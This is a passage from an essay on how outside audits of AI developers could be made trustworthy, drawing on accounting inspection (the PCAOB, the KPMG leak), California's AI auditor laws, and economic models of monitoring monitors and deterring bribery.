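- The developer has no veto over the report or its conclusions. It gets a draft two weeks before publication to point out factual errors, and it may publish a reply.
- If the developer ends the audit early, the auditor may publish the findings so far.
- The developer may cite the audit in public only with a link to the full published report, which anyone may share.

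Most of these terms have precedents. In March 2026 METR (2026) checked five redactions, each with a stated reason, in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. California's 2025 law on advanced AI lets developers redact the safety documents they must publish, but requires them to describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. American courts have gone further with government secrecy. Since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), agencies sued under the Freedom of Information Act have generally had to itemise what they withhold and explain why, and a judge can read the documents in private.

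The right to publish a refusal works best if the developer must also announce each audit when it begins. Suppose auditors examine 100 consultations, 30 of which contain a serious fault, and find 24 of the 30. Developers block all 24 critical reports, and 8 clean reports go unpublished for innocent reasons. If developers had not announced the audits, the public would see only 68 clean reports. If they had announced all 100, the public would also know that 32 reports were missing. Three quarters of the missing reports would be critical, so a missing report would look suspicious and a developer would gain much less by blocking one. Medical journals began to require advance registration of clinical trials in 2005 for much the same reason.

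Developers can refuse to sign terms like these. METR probably wouldn't have seen Anthropic's internal data in 2026 if it had insisted on publishing all of it. While audits remain voluntary, an auditor may have to accept broader grounds for redaction in return for more access, and whether that is a good trade depends on what is withheld. The auditor should give up the right to disclose refusals and redactions last, since such disclosure does little harm to an honest developer and reveals no trade secrets. An auditor who can't get even that right should decline the work, because the developer could publicize a favorable report and suppress a critical one.

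## Inspecting and licensing the auditors

An auditor with good terms and full access can still skip the work, and readers of the finished report would be unable to tell. In Gujarat, the researchers guarded against this by having other people repeat a fifth of the measurements. In the United States, accounting auditors have been checked on a much larger scale. Audit firms reviewed one another until 2002, and a public board has inspected them since then.

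### When accounting firms reviewed each other

From 1977, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national body, ran a peer review scheme for firms that audited public companies. Every three years, each member firm had another firm examine its procedures and the files of some of its audits. The reviewers then wrote a public report.

No large firm failed a review in the scheme's 25 years. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in late 2001 and gave it a clean report, which came out within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy. Deloitte had not examined the files from the Enron audit.

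A Public Oversight Board supervised the reviews, but the AICPA's member firms paid for it. In 2000 the SEC asked the board to check whether the big firms were obeying the rules against owning shares in their clients, but the member firms refused to fund the work. The board voted to dissolve itself in January 2002.

Hilary and Lennox (2005) found that audit firms gained clients after a clean peer review and lost them after a critical one, so some companies evidently took the reports seriously. But the critical reports mostly concerned small firms. Among the five largest, a reviewer could expect to need a good review from a competitor soon. AI evaluation has the same problem, probably in a worse form, because only a few organisations do it and many of their staff know each other.

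### How the PCAOB inspects an audit

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act gave the job to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation under the SEC's supervision. The SEC appoints its five members and approves its budget. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on public companies, so the audit firms can't cut off its funding as they could the old board's.

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. Six firms are large enough for yearly inspections. Inspectors mostly examine the audits they consider riskiest, plus some chosen at random. They review a few areas of each audit where mistakes are likely or would be serious, such as how the company recorded its revenue, rather than redoing the whole audit. They read the auditor's file on those areas and question the people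 who did the work.

If the evidence seems insufficient, the inspectors put their criticism in writing and the firm can answer it. The firm later receives a draft inspection report and has 30 days to object before the board finalizes it. Part of the final report is public. Criticisms of the firm's overall quality control stay secret if the firm deals with them within 12 months. Otherwise the board publishes them, as the PCAOB (2026) did with parts of two older reports in September.

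An inspector of this kind mostly reads what the auditor wrote down, whereas the backcheckers in Gujarat returned to the chimney and measured again. Reading the file shows whether the auditor did the work and whether the conclusion follows from it, but is less likely to show that a well-documented number is false.

### What the deficiency rates measure

The best-known result of an inspection is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion. Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026) gives the rates that the PCAOB published in August 2026 for the six largest firms.

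| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The Big Four firms had a combined deficiency rate of 8% in 2025. Inspectors reviewed 64 audits from each firm and found about 20 deficient ones in total. Auditors of brokerages did far worse, with faults in 66% of the audits inspectors selected that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

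An audit is deficient if the auditor didn't do enough work to know whether the company's accounts were right, even if they were. A deficiency rate of 8% among inspected audits doesn't mean that 8% of all Big Four audits are deficient, because inspectors favor risky audits. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits, of which 200 are risky. If 20% of the risky audits and 5% of the others are deficient, the true rate is 8%. Inspectors who choose 50 risky audits and 14 ordinary ones should find about 11 deficient audits out of 64, or 17%. If they choose 20 risky audits and 44 ordinary ones the following year, they should find about six, or 10%, even if the firm's work hasn't changed.

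The rate also depends on how strict the inspectors are. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) puts the Big Four's combined rate at 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022. Audits may have got worse during the pandemic, or inspectors may have become stricter, and the published figures are not enough to separate the two effects. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit firms, adds in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that inspections test compliance with standards and were never meant to be a full assessment of a firm. This argument serves the firms' interests, but it is correct.

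### Whether inspection improves audits

Researchers have found signs that inspection works. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies in the years after Sarbanes–Oxley, and that these tended to be the weaker firms. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections of their auditors began, which is consistent with investors trusting the figures more.

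The most convincing comparison is between foreign auditors. Auditors of foreign companies that sell shares in the United States have to register with the PCAOB, but for years some governments, including China's, refused to let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it couldn't. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in a client's controls. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections started. Governments decided which auditors were open to inspection, so the difference is unlikely to come from better auditors volunteering.

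These studies rely on indirect signs of quality because nobody can observe how many faults auditors miss. Inspection reports also seem to have little effect on which auditor companies hire. Lennox and Pittman (2010) found no link between the PCAOB's findings and audit firms' later market share, although there had been a link under the earlier peer review system. One possible reason is that peer review reports described weaknesses in a firm's quality control, which the PCAOB usually keeps secret. An inspector of AI auditors could publish these weaknesses from the start.

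### How KPMG got the list

Inspectors faulted about half of the KPMG audits they examined in 2013 and 2014, a far worse record than its main competitors had. KPMG responded partly by hiring from the PCAOB. In spring 2015 it recruited Brian Sweet, who had helped lead inspections there and took confidential documents when he left.

In Sweet's first days at the firm, senior colleagues asked him which KPMG audits the PCAOB would inspect that year. David Middendorf, who was in charge of audit quality nationwide, told him to remember who paid him. Thomas Whittle, who managed the firm's inspections, asked for the list, and Sweet sent it.

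Sweet still had friends at the PCAOB. Cynthia Holder, an inspector who wanted a job at KPMG, gave him more confidential material, and the firm hired her that summer. Her former colleague Jeffrey Wada, whom the PCAOB had passed over for promotion, then became the source, and in March 2016 he gave her the list of KPMG audits planned for inspection that year.

KPMG had already signed off on these audits, but the rules then gave auditors 45 days after issuing a report to finish assembling the file. Middendorf, Whittle and a third partner, David Britt, had staff quietly go back over audits on the list whose files were still open. They tidied the papers, filled gaps and in some cases did work that the original team had left out. Early in 2017 Wada offered Holder the next list, which he called the "grocery list", while asking her to help him get a job at KPMG.

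The PCAOB's own controls didn't catch any of this. A KPMG partner learned in advance that inspectors had picked one of her audits and reported the leak, and the firm told the regulators in February 2017. In April, KPMG dismissed one employee and five partners, including the head of its audit practice.

In June 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle with the SEC and admitted the facts. The settlement also covered cheating on internal training exams. Staff had shared answers, and some had lowered the pass mark by changing a number in a web link, which let a few pass with less than a quarter of the answers right.

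Sweet, Holder, Whittle and Britt pleaded guilty to criminal charges. A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud in March 2019, and the judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months. But wire fraud requires taking money or property, and in December 2022 a federal appeals court held in an unrelated case that a government agency's confidential plans did not count as property. The convictions of Middendorf and Wada were overturned in 2023 on the same reasoning, though the SEC's penalty stood. Any law that creates an inspector for AI auditors should therefore make leaking its inspection list an offence in itself, so that prosecutors don't have to prove that the list is property.

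The leak is a case of capture in the second layer. KPMG needed only a few inspectors who knew the industry, earned less than its partners and hoped to join them. It didn't have to bribe the PCAOB or influence its board. Inspectors of AI auditors would be in a similar position, since the obvious recruits are people whom evaluators and developers would also like to hire. A ban on working for an inspected firm for a year or two after leaving the PCAOB would have kept Sweet and Holder out of KPMG, but Wada was still at the PCAOB when he leaked the lists.

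### Pressure from the government above

An inspector's superiors can also weaken it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its duties to the SEC. The Senate removed that provision, but the SEC forced out the board's chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025, went on to replace all but one of the board's members, and cut its 2026 budget by about 9%. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB disciplined auditors 37 times in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and that penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million.

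The Big Four's deficiency rate then dropped from 20% to 8%. George Kramer, who was a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that audits improved so quickly. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), Kramer calculates that if the earlier improvement had simply continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%, and that chance would produce so large a fall only once in about 14,000 times. (The calculation treats the audits as random samples, which they aren't.)

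Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings after firms complained. The SEC can review findings once the board has approved them, and one law firm told auditors this summer that there had "never been a better time" to challenge the inspectors. The four reports are also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Ernst & Young's report was the last and showed the largest improvement. The PCAOB's new chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at Ernst & Young, and neither the PCAOB nor the SEC has said whether the three stayed out of decisions about the firm.

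At least part of the improvement is probably real. Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* notes that the new members took office in 2026, after the 2025 inspections. Bloomberg Law's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) records that in September 2025 the acting chair had already reported fewer serious flaws. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. This evidence doesn't answer Kramer's main suspicion, though, because the new board approved the final reports and could have changed findings that inspectors had made a year earlier.

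Figures from other countries give the sceptics a little support. A survey of audit regulators around the world found slightly more problems in 2025 than in 2024, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. But regulators choose and judge audits differently, so the comparison is rough.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the law keeps drafts, objections and any SEC review confidential. Kramer suggests that companies ask their auditors, who are free to answer, what changed between the draft and the final report. A better rule for inspecting AI auditors would let an inspector's superiors correct mistakes, but require every finding they remove to be published with the reason.

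In late 2026 the PCAOB was still inspecting audits and publishing its findings. Its staff reported in October that audits had improved at a broad range of firms in 2025 (Bramwell 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). Its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, intends to rebuild the inspection programme (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*), so deficiency rates from before and after the change may not be comparable.

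### What exists for AI auditors

No public body inspects the work of AI auditors in this way. California has come closest to creating one, with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026.

AB 1405, whose enacted text CalMatters reproduces, requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that day, nobody may sell or carry out an audit covered by the law without registering. Registered auditors must follow the rules on conflicts and job offers described earlier, keep the documents behind their findings for 10 years, and list in their reports anything they couldn't examine. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General, after giving the auditor a chance to object or fix the problem.

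The agency can investigate when someone reports misconduct, but the law doesn't require it to inspect auditors routinely. This is a serious weakness because the people best placed to report a lenient auditor are its own staff and the developer, which has no reason to complain. The law does forbid auditors from punishing employees who report violations, and an insider exposed the leak at KPMG. But the threat of losing their certificates did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

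Legislators also dropped a provision that would have helped an inspector. An earlier draft, preserved in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), required auditors to describe their methods in enough detail for a third party to judge whether their audits met industry standards. Under the final law, an auditor only has to name the standards it uses and explain any claims about its own accuracy, and it can redact trade secrets.

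The companion law, SB 813, creates a higher status for auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. It calls them independent verification organisations, the same name Fathom uses. The text on CalMatters gives the agency until January 1, 2028 to publish the criteria and to work out how it would suspend an organisation that misrepresents its findings or has conflicts of interest. Companies don't have to hire these organisations, which may charge market rates for their assessments. As in Illinois, payment can't depend on the result. The organisations must report every year on their methods and on changes in their funding.

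Virginia is at an earlier stage. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that HB 797 instructs a legislative commission to study how the state could license AI auditors. Legislators could have a bill to consider in early 2027.

Accreditation is a private alternative already in use. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, describes the policies and procedures a company should have for managing AI, and companies can hire a certification firm to confirm that they follow it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for those firms, including the competence of their auditors. National accreditation bodies check the firms against those requirements. Their assessors read files and observe audits in progress, and they return regularly, which California's agency doesn't have to do. The general rules for certification firms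 also forbid them to certify a system they helped design within the past two years.

However, the developer pays the firm that certifies it, and that firm pays the body that accredits it. The standard also covers management systems, not the decisions they produce. A developer could hold a valid certificate because it had a written procedure for consultations, named someone responsible and reviewed the procedure every year, and still report 62% support for a rule when the correct figure was 55.5%.

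The federal government has asked for outside checks without setting any requirements for the people who do them. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members who receive the reports. The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and talked of a committee of about 10 people to oversee it.

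In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. One signatory could hire a demanding evaluator for months and another a friendly consultant for a week, and both would have met the commitment. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and that certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001 in 2025, so stricter qualifications would probably bring it business. But the accord does have this gap, and its fourth layer doesn't fill it, because the committee that receives the auditor's report belongs to the company under audit.

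### Licensing before there are standards

Some critics think it is too early to license anyone. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, told Illinois legislators in May that frontier AI audits have no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. It argued that an auditor can't certify that a company avoided "unreasonable" risk if nobody has defined the word. The same reasoning applies to licences, because a state that tests applicants needs to know what a competent audit looks like. An official licence might also lead the public to trust methods that nobody has shown to work.

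NetChoice wanted the audit requirement removed, but its factual point is mostly right, and SB 813 has moved in NetChoice's direction. Under an earlier version, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, a new state commission would have written the audit standards. The enacted law instead directs the agency to draw on existing standards and to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

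Supporters reply that a registry can come before the standards and help to produce them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the California laws are a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits. A registry shows who does this work and by what methods, and the requirement to keep documents for 10 years would let an inspector later compare how different auditors handled similar problems. The PCAOB also began by registering firms, in 2003, and wrote most of its own standards afterwards. But it could adopt the accounting profession's existing standards in the meantime, and AI auditors have no equivalent.

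Registration is weak evidence of an auditor's ability. In 2025, 863 of the 1,444 firms registered with the PCAOB did no audits of the kind it oversees, according to caalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026). California's registry will sensibly carry a notice that the state doesn't endorse the auditors listed, though some will surely still use their registration to promote themselves.

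NetChoice's objection applies to some parts of a value-setting audit more than others. Social scientists have sorted written answers into categories for decades and have standard ways of measuring how often two readers agree. A state could already test applicants on this skill by giving them a few hundred responses that experts have classified. No comparable method exists for working out how far an AI assistant changed people's minds before they responded. A licence should cover only the first skill until the second can be tested.

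### Inspecting the auditor of the 62% figure

Suppose the invented auditor has read a random sample of 1,000 responses and confirmed the developer's figure. An inspector appointed by the pool or regulator must then check whether the auditor did the work. The inspector needs access to the developer's records as well as the auditor's file, and could repeat the following steps.

- Classify 200 of the auditor's 1,000 responses again, without seeing how the auditor or the developer's tool classified them.
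- Take 50 submissions from the developer's web server and check that each one appears, unaltered, in the set the auditor received.
- Run the summary tool again with the recorded version and instructions, and look for earlier runs that the auditor didn't mention.
- Interview two of the staff whom the auditor interviewed, and compare their answers with the auditor's notes.
- Compare the auditor's first draft with the published report and ask who requested each change.

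The first step is the most informative. The developer's tool wrongly counted 1,300 of the 20,000 responses (6.5%) as support. If the auditor had copied the tool's answers instead of reading the responses, the inspector would expect to find about 13 errors among the 200. Careful readers also disagree, so 13 differences alone wouldn't prove much, but honest disagreements should go in both directions. If each were equally likely to go either way, all 13 would favour the rule by chance only about once in 8,000 times.

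All of this fails if the auditor knows which 200 responses the inspector will pick. The auditor could read those carefully and copy the tool's answers for the other 800. The audit would then put support at about

0.2 × 55.5% + 0.8 × 62% = 60.7%

which is close enough to 62% for the auditor to confirm the developer's figure. The inspector would find 200 responses in perfect order and conclude that the auditor had read everything. KPMG used its lists in the same way, by improving the files that inspectors were going to open.

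The safest way to keep the sample secret is to draw it only after the auditor can no longer change anything. The auditor would hand over a locked copy of the whole file on the day the report comes out. The inspector would then pick the 200 responses using a random number nobody could have predicted, such as the result of a public lottery, so there would be no list to leak beforehand. KPMG's staff could use the list leaked to them only because they could still change the files.

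Inspectors should also choose at random which steps of an audit to repeat, and now and then repeat all of them. If auditors notice that inspectors always recount responses and never check interviews, they will take less care over the interviews.

An inspector of AI auditors would have to rely more on close reading than on deficiency rates, because there are so few large developers. If the inspector found no faults in five audits a year, the true rate of deficient audits could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. But the inspector could examine every audit instead of a sample, and publish its findings on each.

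## Stopping the regress of auditors auditing auditors

An inspector who rereads 200 of the auditor's responses could be as careless or corrupt as the auditor, and so could anyone who checks the inspector. The Roman poet Juvenal raised the same problem when he mocked husbands who had their wives guarded, asking who would guard the guards. In Plato's *Republic*, written centuries earlier, Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. In the economics Nobel Prize lecture *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) thought Juvenal too pessimistic but agreed that guardians need oversight.

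### The argument and its premises

The regress is an argument that no amount of checking can make an audit trustworthy. It rests on five premises, and rejecting any one of them is a way to answer it.

| Premise | Answer that rejects it |
|---|---|
| Nobody reports honestly unless someone checks them | Some people are honest anyway, or have ambitions that honesty serves |
| Checking an auditor means going over the same work again | A tester can plant a fault and see whether the auditor reports it |
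| Whoever does the checking must be someone new | Checkers can check one another in a circle |
| Everyone else has to take the checker's word | Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the check |
| Each check costs about as much as the last, so the checks must stop somewhere | Each check can be much cheaper than the one below it |

If all five premises hold, the last checker in any chain has nobody to fear and can't be trusted. The last check is therefore worthless, and the checker one step down has nobody to fear either. The same reasoning applies at every step down to the auditor who confirmed the 62% figure, so adding another layer of inspection would lengthen the chain without making any checker trustworthy.

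### Honest officials, voters and circles

Hurwicz's simplest answer is that some people, whom he calls intervenors, don't need guarding. They would refuse a bribe, and they have enough power or standing to discourage others from taking one. He thought that well-functioning societies try to choose such people as judges, but conceded that they may be rare. An AI audit with an intervenor near the top of the chain would be fairly safe, but the developer and the public would probably disagree about who qualifies.

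Ambition can sometimes lead officials to stop corruption even when honesty would not. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own supervisors. Senior judicial officials ended this with a sting operation. Nobody had to force them, because the arrests helped their careers and protected them from blame. A state attorney general might pursue a corrupt AI auditor for the same reasons, if voters cared about the case.

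Voters can be the top layer when they can remove officials who tolerate corruption. In the invented case, they would have to hear about the false count and then act through whichever elected official appoints the inspector. Even then, a misread consultation is unlikely to decide an election.

Hurwicz also imagines three guards. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, so every guard is watched without the need for a fourth. Hurwicz offers this only as a special case, and says it works if watching people makes them truthful. That is a large assumption, since the main dispute is whether watching has that effect.

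*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) objects that the guards could collude. Each has some indirect control over the guard who is supposed to report them, and all three might do better by sharing the treasure. The accounting firms that reviewed one another until 2002 formed such a circle, and they never gave a large member a failing review. A circle would be harder to corrupt if its members had different sources of money and conflicting interests, as an audit firm, a consumer group and a state agency might. It would still be weak if all three depended on the developer's goodwill.

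Hurwicz gives a more general reason why rules alone can't end the regress. People can break rules, so enforcement succeeds only if the forbidden moves are less rewarding than the permitted ones. Hurwicz therefore rejects the definition of "self-enforcing" that economists often use, which is that nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour, because that calculation usually includes only the moves the rules allow. An auditor may also be able to forge a record or take a bribe, so any proposal for auditing the auditors should include bribery among the possible moves.

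### Testing the monitor with a planted fault

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010, final version 2012) shows how to find out whether a monitor did the work without having to redo it. In the first example, a restaurant owner, Ann, employs Bob to compare the money in the till with the night's bills. Ann is too busy to count the money, so only Bob knows whether he counted it.

Neither a simple bonus nor a fixed wage gives Bob a reason to count the money. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one every night without counting, and if she pays a bonus for reporting no mismatch, he can report that every night instead. A fixed wage gives him no reason to lie, but he earns it whether or not he counts. In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes takes money from the till without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only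 if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

In a fuller example, a worker, Friday, can work or shirk, and a monitor, Robinson, can watch Friday or rest. Working and watching each take one unit of effort. The owner wants Friday to work 90% of the time and Robinson to watch half the time. Rahman's contract then has these steps.

1. The owner secretly tells Friday either to work, with a probability of 90%, or to shirk. The owner separately tells Robinson either to watch or to rest, with equal probability. Neither hears the other's instructions.
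2. If Robinson watches, he sees whether Friday worked. If he rests, he learns nothing useful. Either way, he sends the owner a report.
3. When the owner has asked Robinson to watch, Robinson earns money only if his report matches Friday's instructions. He receives 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 for correctly reporting work and 1 / 0.1 = 10 for correctly reporting shirking.
4. Friday earns 1 / 0.5 = 2 if the owner asked Friday to work and Robinson to watch, and Robinson reports work. Otherwise Friday earns nothing.

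If Robinson watches and tells the truth, he expects to earn 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, or 1 after subtracting his effort. If he rests and always reports work, he expects 0.9 × 1.11 = 1, with no effort to subtract. Resting and always reporting shirking also gives him 0.1 × 10 = 1. The three options are equally good for him, so slightly higher payments for correct reports make watching his best choice. Friday's expected payment for working, 0.5 × 2 = 1, just covers the effort, and a small increase would make working Friday's best choice.

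Rahman calls this a trick question, because the owner already knows the answer, and lists similar tests already in use. The US Transportation Security Administration puts images of bombs on airport screeners' monitors. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether they hand in the full amount. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, mixes images of known quality into the ones it asks people to judge.

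The contract works only under certain conditions.

- Robinson must not find out what the owner told Friday. If Friday tells him, Robinson can send the right report without watching, and neither needs to make any effort. Rahman calls this a notable weakness. A modified contract removes Friday's reason to give the secret away, but it can't stop Robinson from buying it. Rahman says that a second worker, Saturday, would make a version that resists collusion possible.
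- The owner must be able to prove afterwards what the instructions were. Otherwise the owner could deny having told Friday to shirk and keep Robinson's 10. Rahman also describes a version that relies on asking Friday instead.
- Neither Robinson nor Friday can run the test. Robinson wouldn't verify Friday's work if he had to pay Friday's wages, and Friday could defeat Robinson's test to avoid paying him.
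- The payments must be large if tests are rare. If the owner asks Friday to shirk only 1% of the time, Robinson's payment for reporting it rises from 10 to 100.

The owner might lie about the instructions to save money, which seems to start the regress again. Rahman describes a version with two workers that removes this motive. Robinson pays the workers according to his report, and pays them penalties if the report doesn't match their instructions. The payments among the three always add up to zero, so the owner has nothing to gain from lying.

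Rahman also argues that a monitor's shortcut doesn't need policing if it gives the same results as proper monitoring whatever the worker does, because it catches misconduct just as well. An auditor who skims the responses has still done the job if they classify every one as a careful reader would.

### What bribery does to deterrence

Suppose that a false report is worth $1 million to an auditor. An inspector backchecks 20% of reports, the same share as for the readings in Gujarat, and always recognises a false one. The auditor expects to lose money by lying only if

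0.2 × penalty > $1 million

so the penalty must exceed $5 million. An auditor with less than that to lose would need more frequent backchecks. At a rate of 50%, any penalty above $2 million would be enough.

The calculation assumes that the inspector is honest. Suppose the penalty is $6 million, but the inspector risks nothing by keeping quiet and will do so for $500,000. The auditor has to pay the bribe only when a backcheck happens, so the expected profit from lying is

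$1 million − 0.2 × $500,000 = $900,000

Raising the penalty to $60 million makes no difference if the bribe stays the same, because the auditor never pays the penalty. A greedy inspector might demand a larger bribe as the penalty rose, which would discourage the auditor from lying, but relying on that would be unwise.

To deter the auditor, the bribe has to cost more than $5 million, so the inspector must expect to lose more than that by accepting it. If a second inspector rechecks 20% of the backchecks, the penalty for the first inspector must exceed $25 million. If the auditor and the first inspector could bribe the second one too, the second inspector's penalty would have to exceed $125 million, which is more than almost any inspector has to lose.

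The penalties grow so quickly because each layer checks only a fifth of the work below it. But there are only a fifth as many backchecks as audits, so the second inspector could recheck them all. If the second inspector did so honestly, the first inspector's penalty would need to exceed only $5 million.

Strulovici proves a more general result about chains in which each monitor investigates the one before. A monitor can investigate, skip the investigation or invent an accusation, and one who finds real wrongdoing can offer to hide it for money. To prevent such deals, the reward for reporting must be at least as large as the culprit's penalty. Otherwise the culprit can pay the monitor more than the reward to stay silent and still lose less than the penalty.

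A reward that large tempts the monitor to invent an accusation. To deter this, the next monitor in the chain must threaten a penalty larger than the reward, because investigations sometimes miss the truth. The larger penalty then requires a larger reward for reporting the invented accusation, and so on. In a simple case where every monitor investigates and detects 80% of invented accusations, each reward must be at least 25% larger than the last. A reward that starts at $1 million is above $9 million after ten layers and about $87 million after 20.

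Strulovici concludes that nobody in the chain investigates honestly if rewards have any upper limit. The proof assumes that investigations can fail, that neighbours in the chain can strike deals without difficulty, and that nobody has ethical motives. Strulovici therefore stresses the importance of ethical behaviour, much as Hurwicz relied on intervenors. The result leaves open whether a short chain could work if it ended with someone honest, or with a check that doesn't depend on any one person.

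### Making side deals harder

Another approach is to make it hard for a monitor and a criminal to agree on a bribe. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2017) model a monitor who sees a crime and a criminal who offers money for a false report. If the authorities later discover that the report was false, the monitor loses their pay. Suppose the crime is worth $1 million to the criminal and the authorities discover 20% of false reports. A monitor paid $5 million would expect to lose $1 million by lying, so a bribe big enough to cover that loss would use up all the criminal's profit. If every monitor is paid the same, $5 million is the lowest pay that will deter the crime.

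The authorities can spend less by keeping each monitor's pay secret from the criminal. Suppose that prosecution would cost the criminal $2 million, and that half the monitors receive $5 million while the others receive nothing. A bribe of just over $1 million would buy any monitor, but leave no profit. A tiny bribe would buy only the unpaid half, and the criminal would face prosecution in the other half of cases, for an expected profit of

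$1 million − 0.5 × $2 million = $0

Neither bribe makes the crime worthwhile, and average pay has fallen to $2.5 million. Ortner and Chassang's best scheme spreads pay more smoothly between the two extremes and lowers the average to about $1.5 million in this example.

The model works the same way if the authorities vary the chance of discovery instead of pay, which would be more practical for an AI audit. A regulator could secretly tell some auditors that it will recheck their entire file, so a developer tempted to offer a bribe wouldn't know which auditors had been warned. New York City did something similar in Operation Ampscam. Police officers posed as inspectors of electrical installations and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them, so contractors could no longer assume that the next inspector would accept a small bribe.

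However, randomising scrutiny works only if auditors can't prove to the developer how closely the regulator is watching them. Otherwise, the developer could tailor each bribe to the auditor's level of scrutiny. Randomising can also backfire when auditors already differ in how much they dislike lying. If many of them dislike it strongly, uniform scrutiny may already make bribery unattractive, and relaxing it for some auditors would let the developer bribe them cheaply.

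Ortner and Chassang also warn that the number of reported crimes is a poor measure of whether such a policy works. Reports may fall because there is less crime, or because criminals have become better at bribing monitors. A regulator that received fewer reports of dishonest AI auditors would face the same uncertainty.

Threats can silence people as effectively as bribes. Suppose a junior auditor knows that the lead auditor never read the responses. If the inspector investigates only after complaints, the lead auditor can tell from any investigation that someone complained, and can threaten in advance to ruin that person's career. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) shows that the inspector must therefore open some investigations without a complaint, and may even need to leave some complaints uninvestigated.

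If one audit in ten leads to a complaint, and the inspector investigates 90% of those audits and 1% of the others, there is a 91% chance that an investigated audit led to a complaint. If the rates are 80% and 20%, the chance drops to 31%, and the junior auditor can plausibly deny having complained. However, many more honest auditors are then investigated. But a lack of complaints can also be misleading. Chassang and Padró i Miquel mention that 99.1% of the feedback in one study of eBay was positive, and attribute this partly to fear of retaliation.

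### Ending the chain in a check that anyone can repeat

Computer security has a similar regress. A compiler is a program that turns human-readable source code into the executable code a computer runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates and use the existing version to compile the next. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how to use this practice to hide a fault.

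1. Thompson changed a compiler to recognise the Unix login program and make it accept a password that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this change.
2. A further change made the compiler recognise its own source code. Whenever someone compiled a new version of the compiler, it would secretly insert both changes.
3. Thompson compiled the altered source, installed the result as the official compiler and then removed both changes from the source code.

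The source code was now clean, but compiling it with the official compiler produced another corrupt compiler. *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, adds that Thompson tried this on a real victim. The victim noticed nothing even after examining the executable code, because the corrupt compiler had also tampered with the tool for examining it.

The same thing could happen in the invented case if the auditor, the backchecker and a second inspector all worked from a file that the developer had prepared. Even if all three counted honestly and carefully, none would notice that 500 responses were missing, because extra layers of auditing don't help when they all rely on the same faulty source.

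*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) presents a way to detect Thompson's fault. The method is simplest when the suspect compiler has compiled its own source code.

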